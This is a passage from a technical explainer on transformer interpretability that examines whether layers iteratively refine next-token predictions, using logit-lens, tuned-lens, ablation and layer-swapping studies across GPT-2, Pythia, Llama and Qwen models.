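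We could remove this noise by replacing the loss on the actual token with the KL divergence from the model's final output. The gradient would then point away from that output, and a cosine that stayed near zero would be stronger evidence that the layers are mostly doing something other than moving the prediction towards it. The loss can also fall a lot when the cosine is small, because the predicted change is the product of the cosine and the lengths of the update and the gradient. A long update almost perpendicular to the gradient can therefore lower the loss as much as a short one directly opposite to it.

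### Would any trained residual network do this?

Some alignment between the layers' updates and the negative gradient is almost guaranteed. Training fits the final classifier to the last hidden state, so the classifier should do worse on earlier ones, and the updates in between must lower the loss overall. If those updates are small, their dot products with the gradient must be negative on average. This would also be true of a model that only summed 48 unrelated contributions, so the Pythia result is weak evidence that layers revise an existing guess.

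It is less clear that every layer should move the prediction towards lower loss. As a contrasting case, Wang and colleagues trained a 24-layer vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a GPT, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and applied its final readout after each layer. The loss was 6.84 nats after layer 16, about what a uniform guess would give (6.91). It fell to 5.11 after layer 22 and 1.30 after layer 24. By this measure, the first 16 layers barely lowered the loss, and most of the drop came in the last two.

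The architecture allows much steadier progress. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with a loss at every layer, it reached 80.2% accuracy by layer 14 and finished at 79.8%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary version. So residual connections allow step-by-step refinement, but training on the final output alone doesn't reliably produce refinement that the final readout can detect.

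Residual connections alone therefore don't guarantee the consistently negative cosines in Pythia. To find out how much training contributes, we would need to measure the cosines in Pythia with random weights and at several points during training. Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the cosine in the last stage of the ResNets during training, and it stayed negative throughout.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published this cosine test for a newer language model, but other measurements bear on the same claim. Measuring the loss before and after each layer is the most direct way to avoid the small-update assumption. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) did this with the logit lens on the largest GPT-2, which had to predict the last word of 330 English idioms. The median loss on the correct word fell at nearly every layer, both for idioms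 the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. This supports the loss-lowering claim well for GPT-2, although the median can fall at a layer that raises the loss on many individual prompts. GPT-2 is also the model family on which the logit lens works best.

The pattern is different in Alibaba's Qwen models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B in the ordinary way and read every layer with the model's output head, perplexity stayed high through the early and middle layers and improved mainly near the end. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) offer a likely explanation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained tuned-lens translators for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the translators' top token matched the final one about 20% of the time from the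 first layer, while the logit lens's top token almost never matched it until the last phase. Only the last fifth or so of the layers wrote the final top token in a form aligned with the unembedding.

On such models, the original cosine test would give little information about the first four fifths of the layers, because the final classifier can't decode their predictions. A better version would calculate the gradient through each layer's translator, to measure whether an update improves the prediction that an affine map can extract. However, a translator may also perform some of the later layers' computation.

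Patrawala and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's updates in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, which we would not expect if each layer moved the prediction steadily towards lower loss. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between one layer's update and the next was about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other, and neither did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

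This is consistent with the Pythia result. When only a tiny part of each update points towards lower loss, two updates can both lower the loss while their remaining parts oppose each other. It also suggests what some of the remainder might be, at least in these models. Patrawala and colleagues propose, but didn't directly test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

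They did test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's update. When they doubled an update, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they shrank it, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion. The response was also selective, in that along an update's strongest directions, the next layer tended either to cancel the content almost completely or to reinforce it by about half. A sum of unrelated contributions would not behave like this, so these layers are revising something, though the experiment doesn't show that they are revising a prediction of the next token.

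## Does the model use the features that the lenses read?

The layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied respond to each other's updates, but the causal-use claim also requires later layers to use the features that a lens reads. A lens can match the output closely even if it reads a copy of the information and later layers use a different copy. Training translators on the model's own output can't prevent this, because both copies predict the output equally well.

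Belrose and colleagues therefore tested the tuned lens by changing hidden states and running the remaining layers.

### Erasing what the tuned lens relies on

They call their first method causal basis extraction. It starts by finding the direction in the hidden state that matters most to the lens. To erase a direction v, they set the hidden state's component along v to its average over a dataset. The influence of v is the average change this makes to the lens's distribution:

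influence(v) = average of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased) )

After finding the most influential direction, they search for the most influential one at right angles to it, then at right angles to both, and so on. The complete set has one direction for each entry of the hidden state.

Suppose two equally common texts have hidden states (1.5, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.5) after layer 2 of the toy model. These states differ only along (1, −1). Erasing that direction turns both into (1.125, 1.125), and the logit lens then gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. The influence of (1, −1) is 0.24 bits. The perpendicular direction, (1, 1), has no influence because moving along it raises all three logits equally.

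Replacing a component with its average instead of zero matters when the component is large but nearly constant. The network may rely on such a component as a fixed offset, and setting it to zero would then damage the output even though it holds no information about the text.

Belrose and colleagues then erased the same directions in the model, at every position at once, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. An unused copy would have a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model, and they found no such direction.

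Part of this correlation may arise because some directions vary much more from text to text than others. Erasing a high-variance direction changes the hidden state more, and we would expect a bigger change to disturb the outputs of both the lens and the model more, regardless of how either uses the direction. Comparing directions of equal variance would remove this effect.

The result also doesn't show that later layers use these directions. The hidden state goes straight into the final sum, so erasing part of it can change the output even if the later layers all ignore that part.

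The model was also sensitive to directions on which the lens barely depends. Even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That is a tiny effect, but Pythia-410M has 1,024 directions. If their effects added up, which they may not, the total would be at least 2 bits.

A later layer can easily depend on something the lens ignores. In the toy model, layer 3 might make a larger update when the two entries of the hidden state have a high sum. Erasing the direction (1, 1) would then change the output but not the lens's reading. Attention probably adds to this gap. A lens reading depends only on the hidden state at one position, but the model's output there also depends on earlier positions, where Belrose and colleagues erased the same direction too.

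### Do the lens and the model change in the same way?

Changing a direction could affect the predictions of both the lens and the model but push them towards different words. For example, it might raise the lens's probability for "trumpet" and the model's probability for "piano". Belrose and colleagues check for this with a second test, which they call stimulus-response alignment.

At each layer, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" replaces the hidden state's components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from another text, chosen at random. It does this at one position at a time. The change in the lens's reading is the stimulus, and the change in the model's output is the response. Since the replacement values come from the model itself, the altered hidden state should be fairly close to what the later layers normally receive, although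 the combination of values may be new.

To compare the two changes, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, for each change, and subtract the average over all tokens. They then compute the cosine between the two resulting lists. They weight each token by its probability in the model's original output, because otherwise the thousands of very unlikely tokens would dominate the result.

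Suppose the lens and the model both initially give "trumpet", "horn" and "piano" one third each. After the swap, the lens gives them 57%, 29% and 14%, while the model gives them 45%, 32% and 23%. Relative to "horn", "trumpet" has gone up and "piano" has gone down by a factor of 2 in the lens and about 1.4 in the model. The similarity is 1, because the measure ignores the size of the change. If the model had moved towards "piano" by the same factor, the similarity would be −1.

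In Pythia-160M, the average alignment was higher at later layers, which Belrose and colleagues did not find surprising. Less computation remains between a late layer and the output, so the early layers are the more demanding test.

Alignment was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, which is good evidence that the tuned lens better approximates the rest of the network. But a translator can do part of the later layers' computation, and a lens whose translator does this will respond to changes more as the model does, whether or not the layer has already made a prediction.

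### What does each component add to the logits?

Because the final logits are a sum, each attention block and MLP makes its own contribution to a token's logit, known as its direct effect:

direct effect = (component's output · token's unembedding vector) / s

Here s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the whole sum. Calculating these contributions is called direct logit attribution. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, this method projects what a single layer adds, while the logit lens projects the running total.

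In the toy model, layer 3 adds (1, −0.25). Suppose that its attention block adds (1.25, 0.5) and its MLP adds (−0.25, −0.75). Attention raises the logit of "Paris" by 2.5 and that of "London" by 1, which shifts the difference between them by 1.5 in favour of "Paris". The MLP lowers the two logits by 0.5 and 1.5, which shifts the difference by another 1, for a total of 2.5. The MLP lowers the logit of "Paris", but "Paris" still gains on "London" because its logit falls by less. Researchers usually compare logits for this reason, since softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit falls by the same amount.

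In a more detailed version of this calculation, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each attention head's contribution by the earlier position it came from, to measure how much different parts of a prompt add to the next token's logit.

The value of s depends on every component, so the effects add up exactly only if we hold it fixed. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) held it fixed to measure these effects in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. A few components had moderately large direct effects on the correct answer's logit, and many had small ones. Some others influenced the answer mainly through the heads that wrote the correct letter, so their direct effects would greatly understate their importance.

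Direct effects can also overstate a component's importance. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a four-layer model in which some components remove what earlier ones wrote, apparently to free up space in the residual stream. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the logit of "trumpet" as a side effect and a later head removes it. Direct logit attribution would assign the two heads large, opposite effects on "trumpet", though neither may have anything to do with predicting it. The logit lens has the same problem, since it would show "trumpet" becoming more likely after the first head and less likely after the second.

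### Later heads respond to an existing prediction

If later components merely added unrelated contributions, removing a head would lower a logit by exactly that head's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how far this fails:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls by 3 but the logit falls by only 1, the self-repair is 2. The paper found some self-repair for individual heads across ordinary training text, though it was incomplete and noisy. The final normalisation can cause some of it, because removing a large contribution shrinks the total and the normalisation then scales up what remains.

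The best-understood case is in the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads raise the logit of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed those heads and measured how much each later head made up for the loss. Two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. These two heads normally lower the logit of "Mary", because they suppress a token that earlier layers have predicted if it already appears in the text. Without the name movers, earlier layers predicted "Mary" less strongly, so the two heads lowered its logit by less.

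This is some of the strongest evidence for causal use, because later heads responded when the running prediction was changed. The experiment also shows that these heads, at least, do not just add independent contributions. However, it covers only a handful of heads on one kind of sentence, and the two suppressing heads push against the model's final answer.

Self-repair is also a reason to be careful with experiments that remove one thing at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied the same task, found that removing the first MLP made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name. Removing any other MLP by itself made little difference, but removing all the others together was about as harmful as removing the first. Similarly, in causal basis extraction, a direction that seems unimportant by itself may matter a great deal in combination with others.

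### Words in the MLP weights

An MLP's output is itself a sum. Each of its neurons has a fixed output vector, and the text determines only how strongly the neuron adds that vector to the hidden state:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … 

v₁ is the first neuron's vector, and m₁ is the neuron's strength on the current text. Multiplying v₁ by the unembedding ranks the vocabulary by how much the neuron promotes each token. This ranking is the same for every text, except that it reverses when m₁ is negative.

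In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied ten random feed-forward vectors from each layer of two models, the smallest GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for themes among the 30 tokens each vector promoted most. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom".

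| What they projected onto the vocabulary | Top tokens that fit a theme, GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole MLP outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The figures for single vectors and whole outputs exclude themes made up of punctuation or common function words. Including them raises the whole-output figures to 46% and 39.4%. Single vectors had themes at every depth, so even early MLPs write some content in a form the unembedding can decode. But whole MLP outputs were no more readable than random vectors. If a layer mainly revised a guess at the next word, we might expect its whole output to be the easiest thing to read.

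Geva and colleagues also examined how a token reaches the top of the logit lens's ranking. They took the ten largest contributions in each MLP of a 24-layer GPT-2, on 2,000 passages from Wikipedia. When the model's final prediction moved into first place and stayed there, these contributions raised its logit by 1.3 on average. When a leading token had its biggest drop in rank, they still raised its logit by 0.1 on average, so it fell mostly because other tokens rose faster. In the Wikipedia model the averages were close to zero in both cases, so the evidence for promotion comes mainly from GPT-2.

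They also found that increasing the strength of ten chosen vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%. This is some causal evidence that the words a vector promotes partly indicate what happens when we strengthen it. It doesn't show what the vector does at its usual strength, where other neurons and later layers may matter more.

Later work supports the general picture but suggests that single neurons are often the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes neurons tied to one next token, such as a neuron for "an" that researchers had found from its output weights. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. No single neuron in the MLP it examined favoured the right years well, but the sum of the ten most important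 neurons did. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reports that, more generally, groups of neurons add up to concepts, and that one neuron can belong to several groups.

When GPT-J does addition, most of the neurons that write the answer are in late layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identified the 4,587 neurons that mattered most for addition in this 28-layer model and found that about 700 of them provided 80% of the direct effect. Of the neurons with the largest direct effects, 84% came after layer 18. Earlier MLPs can still be essential to the sum without writing the answer to the logits.

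Both lenses are also limited because they read a vector as a list of words. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on a small Qwen model scores "bug" above "insect". But the unembedding has only one vector for "bug", so the score doesn't show whether the hidden state holds the software sense or a mixture of senses. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by dividing each token's vector into features that several tokens share, such as one for software defects.

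### Effects that pass through later layers

A feature can reach the output directly or by changing what later layers write. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, measured both routes for features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the residual stream. Suppose two modules remain after a feature v enters the hidden state, where a module is an attention block or an MLP. For a small change, the amount of v that arrives at the end is

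(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

where I leaves a vector unchanged and J₁ is a matrix for how the first module's output responds to a small change in its input. The logit lens keeps only the first term, v. The second and third terms are the responses of each module to the feature, and the last is the second module's response to the first module's response. Each further module doubles the number of terms. From layer 18 of a 24-layer model, 12 modules remain and there are 4,096 terms, though most of them may be tiny.

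Query Lens includes every term, averaged over sample texts, and then multiplies by the unembedding. For one feature in the earliest GPT-2 layer tested, the logit lens's top tokens included "resil", "SCP" and "biologist", with no obvious theme. Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation", "forests" and "WWF" for the same feature.

Lee and colleagues also checked the predicted words against the model's behaviour. They artificially activated each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and listed the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The table shows how many of those tokens each method had placed in its own top 25.

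| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens scores highest in every model, but all the scores are low. Even in GPT-2, the logit lens identifies only about three of the 25 tokens and Query Lens about four. An approximation for small changes may also be inaccurate when a feature is steered hard.

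Whether including the indirect routes helps depends on the layer. In a separate comparison on Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens scored 1.0% at layer 7 and Query Lens scored 4.6%. At layer 22 the logit lens did better, with 18.3% against 15.6% for Query Lens. Lee and colleagues explain that the indirect effects vary from text to text, so an average over them is noisy. Near the output there is little indirect effect left to capture, and the noise outweighs the benefit. A version with only the direct term and the single-module responses did about as well as the full version or better at all four layers they tried.

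The tuned lens did slightly worse than the logit lens on average, even though its translators approximate the remaining layers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the translators' training on whole hidden states, in which many features are active at once. A single feature is a very different input. This doesn't contradict the causal basis extraction results, because Belrose and colleagues erased directions from whole hidden states. But it means we may learn little about any one feature from a translator that reads whole hidden states well.

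Lee and colleagues also propose that each layer responds only to the part of a feature that lies in the layer's own small subspace. They fitted low-rank maps from features at one layer of GPT-2 to the responses of a later layer. Maps to the same later layer were much more alike than maps to different later layers. But as the paper defines it, this comparison covers the maps' output directions. A layer could write to the same few directions while reading from many, so the result only weakly supports the proposal.

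### Small models and larger ones

For small models, there is good evidence that the features a tuned lens uses also affect the output, and that the lens's reading tends to change in the same direction as the output. There is less evidence that later layers use those features as a prediction to improve. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 come closest to showing this, but the experiments on Pythia can't distinguish a later layer's use of a feature from the feature's direct effect on the output.

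Running causal basis extraction on a much larger model would take a lot of compute, because it requires a separate search for every entry of the hidden state at every layer. The hidden state has 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Belrose and colleagues suggest searching for a whole group of directions at once. The newer Query Lens experiments stop at 4 billion parameters, where Query Lens beat the logit lens by less than one percentage point on features from sparse autoencoders. The study of Chinchilla, a far larger model, used direct attribution on multiple-choice questions and didn't test a lens.

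Larger and newer models may differ, because in the two 32-billion-parameter models that Lombardo and colleagues tested, most layers don't write the prediction in the unembedding's format. The information a tuned lens reads from those layers would therefore have to reach the output mostly through later layers. A correlation of 0.89 in such a model would be much better evidence that the model uses the features the lens reads than it is in Pythia-410M, because the direct route to the unembedding could explain little of it.

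## Do all layers refine the prediction, or only the later ones?

If each layer of a GPT makes a small improvement to one prediction, removing a single layer should do little harm. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B. They removed each of its 32 layers in turn, passing the hidden state through unchanged, and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer raised the perplexity by an amount they call nearly imperceptible.

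### Why can a model lose a layer?

The experiment repeats an older one on image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed single blocks from a trained ResNet with 54 blocks, and single layers from VGG, a classifier without residual connections. VGG fell to chance whichever layer they removed. In the ResNet, only the blocks that shrink the image between stages made a noticeable difference, and even that was modest. Belrose and colleagues cite this study as also finding the first layer exceptionally important, but Veit and colleagues single out the shrinking blocks instead. (Jastrzębski and colleagues did find that the first block was essential in two of their ResNets.)

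If each layer refines the prediction only slightly, that would explain why models tolerate removing a layer. Similarly, skipping any one of the three steps in the earlier Newton's method example gives 1.4167 instead of 1.4142, an error of less than 0.2%, because the remaining steps still improve whatever estimate they receive.

But a model could tolerate the removal of a layer just as well without refining a prediction. Suppose again that the final logits are the sum of 48 unrelated contributions of equal size. If one were removed, the sum would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the original. Redundancy could also explain the tolerance. Two layers might write the same information, so that the model can lose either but not both, or later attention heads might make up for what was removed, as some do in GPT-2.

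Veit and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, in which a residual network behaves like many shallow networks voting together. For two blocks f₁ and f₂ and an input x, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

With two residual blocks, a signal can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so 54 blocks give 2^54, and removing one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one path, so removing any layer breaks it.

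Counting paths doesn't show that they work independently, because f₂ receives the sum of x and f₁(x), and its output may depend on both. To test this, Veit and colleagues removed increasing numbers of blocks at once. The error rose smoothly, as it does when models are removed from an ensemble, and was still only about 20% on a ten-class task with ten blocks missing. It also rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks. When they measured the training gradient along individual paths, almost none came from paths longer than about 20 blocks, although the average path has 27. So training may not build a chain of 54 steps in which each depends on the one before.

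These experiments are evidence against a strict hierarchy. If, for example, one layer detected curves and the next combined them into circles, removing the first layer would make the circle detectors fail. The experiments don't show whether the remaining layers revise a shared prediction or add separate contributions to the output.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, one change at a time. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original predictions, and models with more layers were more robust. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic and spread the model's probability thinly over many tokens.

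Up to 28% of a model's top tokens can change without a large rise in perplexity. For example, if "trumpet" and "horn" are nearly tied, a slight disturbance changes which one comes first but barely affects the loss.

Lad and colleagues view the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run side by side, so the first MLP sees only the current token, and every later layer receives the first MLP's processed version of that token. If they are right, the first layer is indispensable because it prepares the input, which has little to do with refining a prediction.

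The last layer is harder to interpret. Swapping it with the layer before it broke the Pythia models but left GPT-2's predictions largely intact. Lad and colleagues also write that removing the last layer breaks a model, which doesn't fit Belrose and colleagues' result for Pythia-6.9B.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. In a strict hierarchy, swapping would do more harm, because it gives both layers the wrong input. But swapping still did some harm, so the layers don't just add unrelated contributions, whose sum would be the same in any order. The middle layers therefore depend partly on each other's output.

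A further comparison, on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, measured how swapping layers changed their outputs. In the first half of the network, when an MLP ran one step early, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it had replaced than to its own. It seems to have responded to the state it received and performed the next step of the computation. In the second half, MLPs produced much the same output in either position, and that output was orthogonal to their neighbours' outputs. The study's strongest sign of successive revision therefore comes from the earlier layers, even though it found little progress on the prediction there.

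### Four proposed stages

Based on these experiments and earlier work, Lad and colleagues propose that language models go through four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention favours the last five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features useful for this token or later ones | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress |
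| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | More neurons promote particular tokens, and the logit lens nears the output |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away obsolete features and adjust the final distribution | Suppressing neurons outnumber promoting ones |

Detokenization is needed because a model's tokens often aren't whole words. In the second layer of Pythia-2.8B, one attention head moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece, which attends most strongly to the first piece. The share of attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth, which is consistent with early layers combining nearby tokens.

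The feature-engineering stage, which runs to roughly the middle of the network, matters most for judging iterative inference. Earlier studies found that probes for facts about places and dates improve rapidly in these layers, and that altering hidden states there strongly affects sentiment and factual answers. Yet when Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer, the KL divergence from the final output fell very little during this stage. If we take that result at face value, about half the layers build features without improving a prediction, and the completeness claim is false.

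Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, more than one stage can happen at once, and the measurements are averages over many tokens. An average could look like four stages even if the model produced "of" after "field" and the answer to a factual question in very different ways. They also can't say why GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia. GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages redundancy, but its layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less.

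### Prediction and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their effects on the logits to find out where the model starts to produce candidate tokens. They calculated these effects as Geva and colleagues had, by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding. Most neurons slightly affect many tokens. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, so its effects have high kurtosis (a few extreme values) and positive skew (the extremes are mostly increases). For example, it might raise the logits of tokens that end in "ing". A *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens, so its effects have high kurtosis and negative skew.

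Across 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and became more common until about 85% of the way through. As they increased, the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final output began to fall sharply. In the last few layers, prediction neurons became less common and suppression neurons outnumbered them, but the prediction kept approaching the final output, in some cases faster than before.

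The late suppression neurons may remove unsuitable tokens, delete features that are no longer useful, or reduce the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the distribution's entropy rose in the final layers, so the prediction became less certain, although the stage's name suggests sharpening. This still counts as refinement, because changing the model's confidence can lower the loss without changing the top token.

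Lad and colleagues describe the prediction neurons as an ensemble whose members vote. To test this, they trained linear probes to tell from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons were more accurate than probes that used one, and sometimes more accurate than the model itself. This is weak evidence of voting, because a probe with more inputs can nearly always do better, and deciding whether the next token is "ing" is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, as the model does.

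The definition of a prediction neuron also has the same weakness as the logit lens, since both use the unembedding. It would miss an early-layer neuron that promoted "trumpet" in a format other than the output format. The rise at the midpoint could therefore mark where layers begin to form predictions, or only where they begin to write them in the output format.

### The midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B

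In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the same change in several ways without a lens. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

They first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the hidden state it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and grew again in the last few layers. Some decline would happen in any residual network, because the hidden state gets longer as updates accumulate. If every update had length 1 and pointed in an unrelated direction, the hidden state would have length 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64, so the ratio would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. But this decline would be too gradual to produce the sharp drop near the middle.

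They also measured the cosine between each update and the hidden state, whereas the loss-lowering test used the cosine between the update and the gradient. A positive cosine means that the layer strengthens what is already in the hidden state, a negative cosine means that it erases some of it, and a cosine near zero means that it writes something new. In the toy model, layer 3 adds (1, −0.25) to (1.5, 0.75), which gives a cosine of 0.76. In Llama, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle.

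That pattern suggests that the first half of the layers replaces content and the second half amplifies it. But Csordás and colleagues point out that the cosine can mislead, because a layer that erases an old feature while writing a new one looks the same as a layer that only erases.

Skipping a layer gives more direct evidence. They ran the model with layer s removed and measured how much this changed the update F of each later layer l:

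influence(s → l) = ‖ F(l) − F′(l) ‖ / ‖ F(l) ‖

Here F′(l) is what layer l adds when layer s is skipped. The measure takes the largest value over all positions and prompts, so that a layer used only occasionally still shows up. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet both changed the output by about the same amount, so the late layers matter to the answer even though they depend little on one another.

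Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network refines the output distribution, which is true in the sense that each late layer moves the distribution closer to its final form. But if late layers write nearly the same updates when an earlier late layer is missing, they behave more like a sum of separate contributions than a series of corrections to a guess. Under iterative inference, we would expect these layers to depend more on each other's updates, since this part of the network looks most like refinement. They do have some influence on each other, however, and Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in a smaller Llama 3 model respond to their neighbours, mostly in the first two thirds of the network.

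### Work for the current token and for later tokens

A layer may help the model predict tokens further ahead instead of the next one. To separate these roles, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on the positions after it. Skipping layers in the first half had a large effect on later tokens, while skipping layers in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers near the top.

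Some of this difference follows from the architecture. A later position can use what layer 60 wrote at an earlier position only through attention in layer 61 or above, and it can't use what the last layer wrote there at all. The effect on later tokens must therefore shrink towards the end of the network. As with the update sizes, though, the architecture doesn't require the effect to drop sharply in the middle of the network.

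At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the logit lens's output and the model's final output started to fall, and their top five tokens started to overlap. A change in the format of the hidden states could explain this by itself. But the skipping results don't depend on the unembedding, and they suggest that the first half of Llama prepares information that later layers and positions use, while the second half works mostly on the next token.

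Ten maths problems are a small sample, and the pattern is weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but its early layers don't seem to use one another's results from earlier positions. They accumulate information until around layer 40, where the model begins to combine it.

### Does the dividing line move?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the dividing line. They define a model's effective depth as the layer where it switches from composing features to refining its output, and they locate that layer in three ways. The first is where the cosine between the updates and the hidden state turns positive. The other two use the logit lens: where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the top five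 tokens passes 0.3. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, they found the switch at these depths, as a share of all layers:

| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL falls by half | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the share stays roughly constant as models grow, so a larger model has more layers both before and after the dividing point. Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers, but they tested only one pair of models.

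But the three measures disagree. In the 32B model, the switch appears about 20 percentage points later with the logit lens than with the cosine. The thresholds account for some of the gap, since the KL divergence has to start falling before it can fall by half. Format may account for more, since Lombardo and colleagues found that the logit lens misses early predictions that trained translators recover in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

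Hu and colleagues admit that the logit-lens measures are unstable. For one small model, the KL measure put the switch at 7% of the model's depth on GSM8K, but at 75% and 89% on two other datasets.

### Do harder questions take more layers?

If layers work through a problem in sequence, a question with more steps should keep later layers busy. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e on later tokens:

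depth score = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 16.7, and if the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is 23.3. The score didn't rise when factual questions needed more steps or when competition maths problems were harder, in tests with 20 examples at each level.

They also replaced one token's hidden state at a time with an uninformative average and checked how deep in the network this still affected the answer. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer, including the numbers needed only for the last steps. A model that calculated one step at a time should have needed those numbers until a later layer.

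The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss any extra computation the model does in its last layers at the position where it produces the answer.

Hu and colleagues also found no clear effect of task difficulty on effective depth, in tasks from everyday sentence completion to contest maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning had about the same effective depth as the models they were trained from. They seem to reason better by producing more tokens, each with the same amount of processing as before.

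The results of a more controlled experiment partly conflict with this. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used short family stories that end just before a single-word answer. In a two-step story, for example, Anna has a son, Ben, who has a sister, Clara, and the model has to complete "Clara is Anna's". They used 100 stories of each length, up to ten steps.

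The logit lens gave a high probability to family words from about two thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of all lengths. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, the rise began several layers earlier for short stories. A change of format should affect short and long stories alike, so it can't easily explain this difference.

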